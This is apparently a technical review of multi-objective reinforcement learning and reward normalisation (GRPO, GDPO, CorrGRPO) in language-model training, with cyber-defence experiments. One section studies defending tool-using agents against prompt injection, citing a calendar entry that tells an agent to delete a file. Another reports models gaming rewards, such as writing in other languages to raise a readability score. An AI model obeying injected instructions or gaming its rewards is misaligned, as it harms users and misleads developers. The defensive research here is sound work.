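Non-linear rules change priorities for a different reason. Suppose a designer can choose among three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on two objectives, such as security and continuity of service. Their expected returns are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are on the Pareto front, since neither extreme beats the compromise on both objectives.

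With a weight of $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, the three policies score $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. At least one of the extremes always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the best. If the compromise were worth (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would score highest at any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe the general case, in which linear weights cannot select policies in a concave part of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

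Chebyshev scalarisation can. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value $z_i$ on each objective, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ w_i\,\bigl(z_i - J_i(\pi)\bigr)$$

| Policy | Weighted sum, equal weights (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall, equal weights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |
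| (4, 4) | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |

The best achievable value here is 10 for each objective. The Chebyshev rule picks the compromise for any $w$ between 0.375 and 0.625, and one of the extremes outside that range. A designer who switches from a weighted sum to this rule can therefore change the agent's behaviour while keeping the same weights.

The result can also depend on whether the rule applies to single steps or to whole returns. Suppose an agent earns (1, 0) in one step and (0, 1) in the next. A rule that takes the smaller of the two numbers gives 0 for each step, or 0 in total. The same rule gives 1 when applied to the summed returns, (1, 1). A weighted sum gives the same answer either way.

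### Averages over episodes and results within one

One reply to the three-policy example is that the designer could flip a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme policies. The average returns would then be (5, 5), which is better than the compromise policy's (4, 4) on both objectives. If such mixtures are allowed and only averages matter, no one should choose the compromise.

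But every episode still ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10). A company that runs the defender on thousands of similar networks, and can offset losses on one with gains on another, may care mainly about the average. A good average does little for the owner of one network if it has no security one day and no service the next. The average is also inadequate if a single bad episode does permanent damage, or if different people bear the losses in different episodes.

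The two cases correspond to two ways of applying a utility function $u$, which scores a list of returns $\mathbf{G}$:

$$u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\bigr) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr]$$

The first scores the average returns, and the second averages the scores of individual episodes. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the second the expected scalarised return. Both give the same number if $u$ is a weighted sum, but they rank the choices in opposite orders if $u$ is the smaller of the two returns.

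| Choice | Average returns | Utility of the averages | Average utility per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every time | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between the extremes | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

When utility applies to each episode's returns, the best action can depend on what has already happened in that episode. If the security return is far above the service return, only better service can raise the smaller of the two. An agent that doesn't track both totals cannot tell which objective has the smaller return.

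### The dispute over whether one scalar is enough

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a related claim about intelligence. They argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, and they preferred a general solution based on scalar reward to special methods for handling several objectives.

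Vamplew and colleagues replied that scalar rewards are the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. They pointed to concave parts of the Pareto front, which linear weights cannot find, and to strict priorities, where no gain on a lower-priority objective can make up for any loss on a higher-priority one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which goals a scalar can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A scalar reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

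- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed discount.

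The example with three policies shows what these conditions rule out. Suppose the designer wants the smaller of the two average returns to be as large as possible. Then (4, 4) is better than (10, 0), because its smaller return is 4 rather than 0. Mixing each of them half and half with (0, 10) gives averages of (2, 7) and (5, 5), so the preference reverses. This violates independence, so no scalar reward can represent the goal. A weighted sum with equal weights gives (10, 0), (0, 10) and the coin flip between them the same score of 5, so it cannot rank the coin flip above the other two.

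If the designer instead cares about the smaller return within each episode, they still prefer the compromise even when mixing is allowed. A scalar reward can then express the goal, but it must depend on more than the latest step. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms guarantee a reward based on the whole history, equal to the change in utility after each step. Here the training code would reward the agent whenever the smaller running total went up. The concave front is therefore a sound objection to weighted sums, but a weaker one to scalar rewards in general.

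Later work has concentrated on goals that break the axioms. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives, but argue that many drives are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. For example, an animal may need to gather food while keeping its average risk below a survival threshold. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, whereas a fully observed task with a scalar reward always has at least one best policy that is deterministic. A limit on a defender's average number of restores has the same structure as the animal's limit on risk.

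Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop continuity instead. They consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. Representing that preference takes two numbers, compared in order of priority. A designer may still be able to use a single reward, because in a fully observed task with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty for the bad outcome leads to the same best policy. But the penalty needed depends on the task and may be enormous, and very large penalties can disrupt learning.

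Completeness can also be questioned. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts cannot be measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues' theorem specifies only what a designer must assume when writing a single reward, and they do not deny that people have such goals.

The CAGE 2 reward meets all five axioms because it is already a sum of penalties. Splitting it cannot recover a limit or a strict priority that the organisers left out. Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping the objectives apart that do not depend on the axioms. The designer can see which objective led to a decision and can adjust the trade-off when people's needs change. *LEMUR* (2026) adds that a single reward learned from human comparisons can blur together criteria that people regard as distinct.

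Adjusting the trade-off may still require more training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains that changing the weights does not change what the component critics have to predict, so a designer can re-score an existing policy at once. But those predictions describe the policy that the agent already follows. If a network's owner makes continuity of service ten times as important, the designer can use the old critics to estimate how badly the current defender does by the new standard, but not how well a defender trained for that standard would do. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend learning several policies in advance, one for each likely set of priorities.

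## How normalisation reweights several rewards in language-model training

Some recent methods for training language models divide each reward component by its own standard deviation before adding the components together. If a developer rewards a model for a correct answer, for the required format and for staying under a length limit, this division changes how much of one the model should give up for another. Splitting a reward into components does not by itself change an agent's priorities.

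### GRPO adds the rewards first

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. The training code scores every answer on every component, adds up the weighted scores, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$R_j = \sum_i w_i\,r_{i,j}, \qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in answer $j$ the same advantage $A_j$, then updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's.

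Because GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, the reward that varies most within the group largely determines which answers get the highest advantages. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$ and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

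*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, raises another objection. Suppose a group has two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. The table compares GRPO with the paper's method, which normalises each reward separately.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
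| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that when one answer earns neither reward, the other should get a stronger signal for earning both than for earning just one. GRPO still ranks the answers correctly within each group, but it loses the size of the gap between them, which indicates how much one prompt should count compared with another.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to rewards that can take any value. Within a group, GRPO treats two answers with the same total reward alike, even if their individual rewards differ. It should do so if the weights express what the designer wants, because answers with equal totals are then equally good. But if the weights are an accident of the units in which someone wrote each reward, the total means little and some correction is reasonable.

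### GDPO and effective weights

Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each component within the group and then adds:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of component $i$ in that group. The effective weight of the component is therefore $w_i/\sigma_i$. The designer has to apply $w_i$ after normalising, as Liu and colleagues do, because a weight applied earlier would also multiply $\sigma_i$ and cancel out. The sum tends to grow as designers add rewards (*MemCalib*, 2026), so GDPO then normalises it across the whole training batch. This step uses the same mean and divisor for every answer, so it does not change the balance between rewards.

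Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt. Four solve the task, and one of those four also breaks a security rule. An answer earns 1 point for solving the task and 1 for keeping the rule. The answer that breaks the rule scores 0.875 below the mean on security, and each answer scores 0.5 above or below the mean on the task. Normalisation divides these differences by each reward's standard deviation, which is 0.331 for security and 0.5 for the task, so the violation becomes −2.65 and the task differences become plus or minus 1.

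| Answer | Number | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task, keeps the rule | 3 | 2 | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| Fails the task, keeps the rule | 4 | 1 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Solves the task, breaks the rule | 1 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |

GRPO keeps the designer's equal weights, so breaking the security rule exactly cancels solving the task. Under GDPO, the effective weights are 3.02 for security and 2 for the task, so one violation cancels about one and a half solved tasks.

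This exchange rate depends on the model's current behaviour and on the group size. If half the answers broke the rule, the rate would return to one for one. If all or none of them did, security would contribute nothing to the update. When only one of $G$ answers breaks the rule, its normalised security score is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 in a group of four and −3.87 in a group of sixteen. The rate can also change during training. *SAW* (2026), which proposes weights that vary with the stage of training, found that in a tool-calling task the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing.

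For rewards of 0 or 1, a short calculation shows what GDPO is maximising. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model earns reward $i$ on some prompt. In a large group, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, and dividing the gradient of $p_i$ by this gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i}$. Leaving aside clipping and the batch step, GDPO therefore increases

$$\sum_i w_i\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

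This scalarisation is non-linear, so raising the share of secure answers from 98 to 99 per cent counts about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. A designer may want that extra weight for security, but it also applies to rare formatting errors.

Normalisation can also magnify differences that do not matter. If half the answers score 0.900 for style and half score 0.901, normalisation turns those scores into -1 and +1, the same values it would give if half the answers had failed the task and half had solved it.

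In other groups the normalised rewards cancel. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the second reward is one minus the first for each answer, so with equal weights the two normalised rewards add up to zero. Liu and colleagues use this example but state that GDPO gives the answers non-zero advantages.

### What GDPO changed in practice

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using groups of four answers and five runs per method. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

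| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

In a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 40.9 per cent accuracy and 82.2 per cent correct format, compared with 39.2 and 81.6 per cent for GRPO. Dividing each reward by its spread probably moved weight from correctness to format, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. Both measures improved even though this shift alone might have lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model also learned better.

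The 0 per cent in the third row needs another explanation, because GRPO's division changes how much each group counts but not the ratio between format and correctness within a group. When answers differ only in format, their total rewards differ little, and the division scales those differences up to match those in other groups. Without it, the signal may be too weak for the model to learn the format.

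For mathematics, the team rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. They trained three models with groups of sixteen. The results on AIME, a difficult school competition, are below, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
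| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

On AIME, both methods shortened answers but reduced accuracy, and GDPO reduced it less. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore overstated for accuracy.

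On coding tasks with one reward for passing tests and one for length, GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO across four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers than GRPO, but the two passed about the same share of tests. GDPO's pass rate was lower than with two rewards on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points. This would be expected if each new reward takes an equal share of the update. Ichihara and colleagues show that with $K$ uncorrelated, separately normalised rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, so adding a third reward lowers this correlation from 0.71 to 0.58.

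### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

In the mathematics runs, the model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only the reduction to 0.25 raised it clearly. They conclude that a model will often maximise the easier reward whatever the weights.

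Another possible explanation, at least for GRPO, is that even the smaller weights were too large. With a weight of $w$ on length, a long answer is better than a short one only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than $w$. At a weight of 1, that is impossible. At 0.5, the extra length has to add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 more than 25. Yet DeepSeek-R1-7B lost only about five points on AIME when GRPO training made nearly all its answers short. Some problems will have needed the length much more than others, but few can have gained enough from it to justify a long answer at a weight of 0.5.

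Their remedy is a conditioned reward, which pays for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. A short correct answer now earns $1+w$, a long correct one earns 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. A long answer is better when

$$p_{\text{long}} > (1+w)\,p_{\text{short}}$$

Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time with a short answer. With conditioning and a weight of 1, a long answer has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. Conditioning therefore changes the best policy as well as the order in which the model learns.

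On AIME, the conditioned reward raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy with GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent, while 12.3 per cent of answers exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3 per cent and 29.2 per cent of answers were too long. Overlong answers also increased steadily as the weight of the conditioned reward was lowered, so the weight again controlled how often answers exceeded the limit.

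Ye and colleagues used a similar condition when training models to describe images. A model received its reward for good writing only if its description was between half and twice the length of a reference description. An upper limit alone did not work, because the model avoided mistakes by writing very little.

### CorrGRPO keeps the numerator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published in September 2026, leave the designer's weighted sum alone and change only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a component with a large scale can dominate GRPO's denominator. In their example with three rewards, the third accounts for 91.1 per cent of the total although it is nearly unrelated to the other two. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation $\rho_{lm}$, which does not depend on scale:

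$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

Within a group, this multiplies every GRPO advantage by the same positive number. In the example with eight answers, +1.29 and −0.77 become +0.56 and −0.34, and the answer that breaks the rule still ties with the safe failure. CorrGRPO therefore keeps the trade-offs the designer set between rewards and changes only how much each prompt counts.

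The effect can be large when the weights differ widely. Hu and colleagues trained coding models on seven rewards, with weights from 0.05 for correct format to 0.60 for passing every test. If the answers to one prompt differ only in format, and half are formatted correctly, GRPO gives them advantages of plus or minus 1, as if they differed in passing the tests. CorrGRPO gives them plus or minus 0.025, compared with plus or minus 0.3 for a group that differs only in passing the tests. Multiplying every reward by ten also makes CorrGRPO's advantages ten times larger, unlike GRPO's, because the correlations stay the same.

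The table shows the average share of coding problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every model size, while GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only at the largest. The order sometimes changed on single benchmarks. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 10.3 per cent of LiveCodeBench problems after training with CorrGRPO and 13.1 per cent after GRPO. Combining the two new methods, by using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's batch step, lowered the largest model's average from 48.9 to 48.2.

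In tool calling, replacing GRPO with CorrGRPO raised the share of completely correct calls from 63.4 to 67.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 57.8 to 59.2 for Qwen3-4B and from 62.0 to 63.4 for Qwen3-8B. The test set had only 80 examples, so the two smaller gains amount to about one example each. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark, the gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points.

### Usefulness against resistance to malicious instructions

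Hu and colleagues also trained agents that use tools for a user and may encounter malicious instructions in the tools' output. In one training case, the user asks for the email addresses of an event's invitees. The event's calendar entry contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to delete a file first. A useful and secure agent reports the addresses and does not delete the file.

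The agent received 1 point for completing the user's task and 1 point if the attacker's goal failed, with equal weights. An agent that does nothing therefore earns 1 point, the same as one that completes the task and obeys the attacker. Neither GRPO nor CorrGRPO can distinguish between these two outcomes.

Training used 1,584 cases from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks, with four attempts per group. The test set contained 21 cases without attacks and 390 with them. None was based on a user task from training. Joint accuracy averages the agent's success with and without an attack, but a case scores zero if the attack succeeds.

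| Model and training | Clean tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 28.6% | 14.6% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 52.4% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CorrGRPO | 95.2% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 38.1% | 30.5% | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 90.5% | 80.0% | 0.3% | 84.5% |
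| Qwen2.5-7B, CorrGRPO | 85.7% | 83.1% | 1.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 71.4% | 32.3% | 19.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 85.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, CorrGRPO | 85.7% | 75.1% | 1.5% | 79.6% |

Both methods made the agents far more useful and more secure than before training. CorrGRPO's advantage over GRPO was large only for the smallest model, and it came from usefulness rather than security. Attackers succeeded in six of 390 cases with CorrGRPO and in none with GRPO. For the largest model, GRPO had slightly higher joint accuracy.

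The team then tested the same agents, without further training, on two other benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 cases, each run with and without an attack. InjecAgent measures only how often attacks succeed.

| Model and training | ASB, clean tasks completed | ASB, completed under attack | ASB, joint accuracy | InjecAgent, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 10.0% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 27.1% |
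| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 21.8% | 9.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CorrGRPO | 26.0% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 64.8% | 47.0% | 42.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 30.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CorrGRPO | 59.8% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 60.0% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 60.0% | 61.5% | 57.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, CorrGRPO | 70.0% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 8.0% |

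CorrGRPO led to higher joint accuracy on ASB and fewer successful attacks on InjecAgent than GRPO for all three models. But joint accuracy on ASB can rise while security gets worse. Subtracting an agent's joint accuracy from its average usefulness gives the usefulness it showed in cases where the attacker won. For Qwen3-8B, this was 11.0 per cent of its total usefulness after CorrGRPO and 5.6 per cent after GRPO. The share was also higher after CorrGRPO for the other two models, at 15.3 per cent against 12.5 and 7.6 per cent against 5.6. On ASB, CorrGRPO therefore made the agents more useful than GRPO did, but no better at resisting attacks.

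It is also unclear why CorrGRPO should have helped here. With four attempts per group and two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, its advantages are between 0.50 and 0.58 times GRPO's in every group. An optimiser such as Adam would largely cancel this nearly uniform halving, though it would also roughly double the relative strength of a small penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The change seems too small to raise joint accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, so variation between training runs may account for part of the gain. Hu and colleagues give one figure per model and method, without a spread across runs. They compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only in coding, so the experiment does not show how normalising usefulness and security separately would have affected the trade-off.

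### When separate normalisation helps and when it does not

In September 2025, Ichihara and colleagues proposed MO-GRPO, which has GDPO's formula without the batch step. They trained models to translate English into accurate and readable Chinese. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing in other languages. The share of its outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7 per cent before training to 68.7 per cent, whereas with MO-GRPO it fell to 5.6 per cent. However, adding a penalty for writing in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. Most of the problem came from a faulty reward, and correcting it removed most of the difference between the methods.

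Separate normalisation made a larger difference in the image-description experiments by Ye and colleagues. Their full method raised a score for correctness and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0, whereas the same method with the rewards summed before normalisation lowered it to 38.0. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain, with average accuracy 2 per cent higher than with GRPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), an image generator trained with GDPO improved on both of its rewards, by 10.5 and 3.5 per cent, whereas training on either reward alone made the other worse.

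Other developers tried GDPO or a variant in four attempts listed in *What Broke & Why* (2026), but none beat a baseline with a single combined reward. One attempt ran out of memory, so it is weak evidence about the method. Two others were diagnosed as failing because the extra rewards diluted the signal for correctness. The document recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct, instead of normalising them alongside correctness.

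GRPO's normalisation can also give a secondary reward too much influence. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with 10 points for success and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in the bonus, and dividing by their standard deviation enlarged these small differences to the scale of an ordinary training signal. With the bonus weighted at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, agents ended up succeeding at most 1 per cent of the time. In the main runs, agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly by settling into predictable situations. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

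The same thing can happen when every answer scores equally well on the main reward. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes training a model whose main reward comes from agreeing with the majority of its own answers. If all the answers agree, even a tiny bonus produces full-sized advantages, and the unanimous answer may be wrong.

In both Wang's experiment and the tool-calling experiment, the division enlarged a small reward whenever the main reward did not vary. The results seem to conflict because removing the division left the tool-calling model unable to learn the format. But the model needed to learn the format, whereas the prediction bonus was only meant as a hint, and normalisation enlarges a small reward regardless of its purpose. GDPO would at least preserve the designer's weight on the bonus, as long as the code applies that weight after normalising.

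When two rewards conflict, normalising each one separately can also leave the model with little to learn. Ichihara and colleagues trained models on a quality score that favours long answers and a reward for matching a reference length. With MO-GRPO, a Llama model's quality score rose from 5.26 to 5.28 and its length score stayed at 0.42. GRPO raised the quality score to 5.56 but lowered the length score to 0.37. They consider it correct for the model to stay near its starting point when both rewards matter equally, but warn that equal weighting can be a problem when one objective should take priority, such as safety over style.

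In another test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and used those fixed values throughout training. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and also prevented the model from exploiting the readability score, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. Fixed divisors also keep the rewards' relative weights constant as the model improves. However, they require representative data from before training, and the researchers found that these statistics differed between types of text, which could make learning unstable.

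## Network defenders trained with several objectives

O'Driscoll and colleagues inferred that agents trained on a split reward "should demonstrate different priorities and behaviour". They ran two kinds of experiment relevant to this inference. One kept the weights the same, so any difference had to come from how well the agent learned, while the other changed the weights.

### Three games on a larger network

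The team built three games from the CAGE 2 penalties and one new reward for keeping users connected.

| Game | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | All CAGE 2 penalties added together | None |
| B | Attacker's access to machines | Disruption and restores |
| C | All CAGE 2 penalties added together | Users' access to services |

In early tests on the standard network, the defender always got the best possible result on Game B's second objective, so there was little trade-off between the objectives. The team therefore raised the number of user hosts from five to nine and the number of enterprise servers from three to six, which also gave the attacker a second route to the operational server. Episodes lasted 512 steps, and the attacker was Meander.

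Games A and B contain the same penalties, but Game A combines them into a single objective and Game B splits them between two equally weighted objectives. The team trained ten agents on each game, using the same multi-objective PPO code and settings. The Game B agents learned about 30 per cent faster and finished with a return about 17 per cent higher.

Because the two components had equal weights, both groups had the same goal, and the higher return means that the agents with the split reward came closer to it. It does not show that their priorities changed. For that, they would have to do better on one component and worse on the other, and the team does not describe such a pattern.

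The meaning of the 17 per cent reduction in loss also depends on the weights used for "equal weighting", which O'Driscoll and colleagues do not state. They treat the two returns as comparable. In Game C the two weights always add up to 1. If they used 0.5 and 0.5 in Game B and compared the weighted returns directly, an unchanged policy would appear to lose half as much, so a loss only 17 per cent smaller would mean a worse defender.

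### Why the split version may have learned better

O'Driscoll and colleagues suggest that one objective may be much easier to learn than the other, or that splitting the reward creates a kind of curriculum in which the agent learns simple things first. The return from disruption and restores did settle earlier in training than the return from the attacker's access. But the algorithm adds the two advantages before it updates the policy, so a curriculum could only work through the critic, which might learn to predict the easier component first. O'Driscoll and colleagues also suggest that the agent learned to protect the operational server without restoring machines. That would be a better policy under either version of the reward, so it does not explain why the agent found it only when the reward was split.

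The critic is a more likely source of the difference. The team lists MORL-Baselines, a public code library, in its settings. The library's documentation page *PGMORL* describes its multi-objective PPO as a rewrite of CleanRL, a standard PPO implementation, with a critic that outputs one value per objective. The page lists support only for continuous actions, but a CAGE 2 defender picks from a fixed list. O'Driscoll and colleagues must therefore have adapted the code, but they did not publish their version.

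A critic with two outputs has smaller errors to correct. Suppose an untrained critic overestimates one component by 6 points and the other by 4. A single output for the sum is off by 10, a squared error of 100, while two separate outputs have squared errors of 36 and 16, or 52 in total. The team clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 0.5. If their code clips the policy's and critic's gradients together, as CleanRL does, a single critic's larger errors leave less of each update for the policy. Shared clipping caused the same kind of problem when Bates and colleagues added a constant to the reward.

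The settings also limit how far the critic's estimates can move. In each round of updates, PPO's optional value clipping stops training the critic on a state once its estimate has moved by more than a set amount, here 0.2. Each round used 16 copies of the game for 512 steps, so 750,000 training steps allow about 91 rounds. At 0.2 points a round, one output can move by roughly 18 points during training, and two outputs can together move by about 36. Even the best defender in Game C lost 1.3 points a step, which gives a typical state a value of about −130 at a discount of 0.99. Unless the code rescaled the rewards first, neither critic could reach that value, but the one with two outputs would get closer.

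Two other explanations fit less well. The team normalised advantages, which cancels the halving that weights of 0.5 would cause in the combined advantage. The weights would not shrink the critic's targets either, because in the documented code the critic predicts each component before the weights apply. Separate normalisation of each objective is also unlikely to have changed the balance between them, because CleanRL normalises advantages during the loss calculation and the team had combined them before that step.

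Retraining the Game A agents with separate gradient clipping and no value clipping would test the critic explanation. If they caught up, the advantage of splitting would be due to these settings. Either way, the advantage may not carry over to other algorithms. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), who also extended PPO to several objectives, describe unstable learning as a general difficulty of multi-objective deep reinforcement learning.

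### Trading defence against user access

In Game C, the second objective counts the ports, or network connection points, that a simulated user can reach on randomly chosen machines. Restoring a machine closes any services the defender has started there, so it lowers this count and also incurs the usual penalty. However, the only services a CAGE 2 defender can start are decoys, so the count may include fake services that no user needs, and a defender could raise it by placing more of them.

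O'Driscoll and colleagues trained one agent for each of eleven pairs of weights and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. Their appendix lists the average returns without the corresponding weights, but the order matches their description of the results. The returns are too large to be discounted, so they must be plain totals over 512 steps. The last column shows which of the eleven agents would score highest under each row's weights.

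| Defence weight | Access weight | Defence return | Access return | Defence weight of the highest-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −687 | 2,360 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −733 | 2,488 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −716 | 2,699 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −781 | 3,218 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 | 0.3 |
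| 0.2 | 0.8 | −2,153 | 5,262 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 | 0.1 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 | 0.0 |

Changing the weights changed what the defenders did. Small shifts in weight from defence to access gained the most access for each defence point lost. Compared with the agent trained only on defence, the agent at (0.7, 0.3) gave users 50 per cent more access and lost only 8 per cent more defence points.

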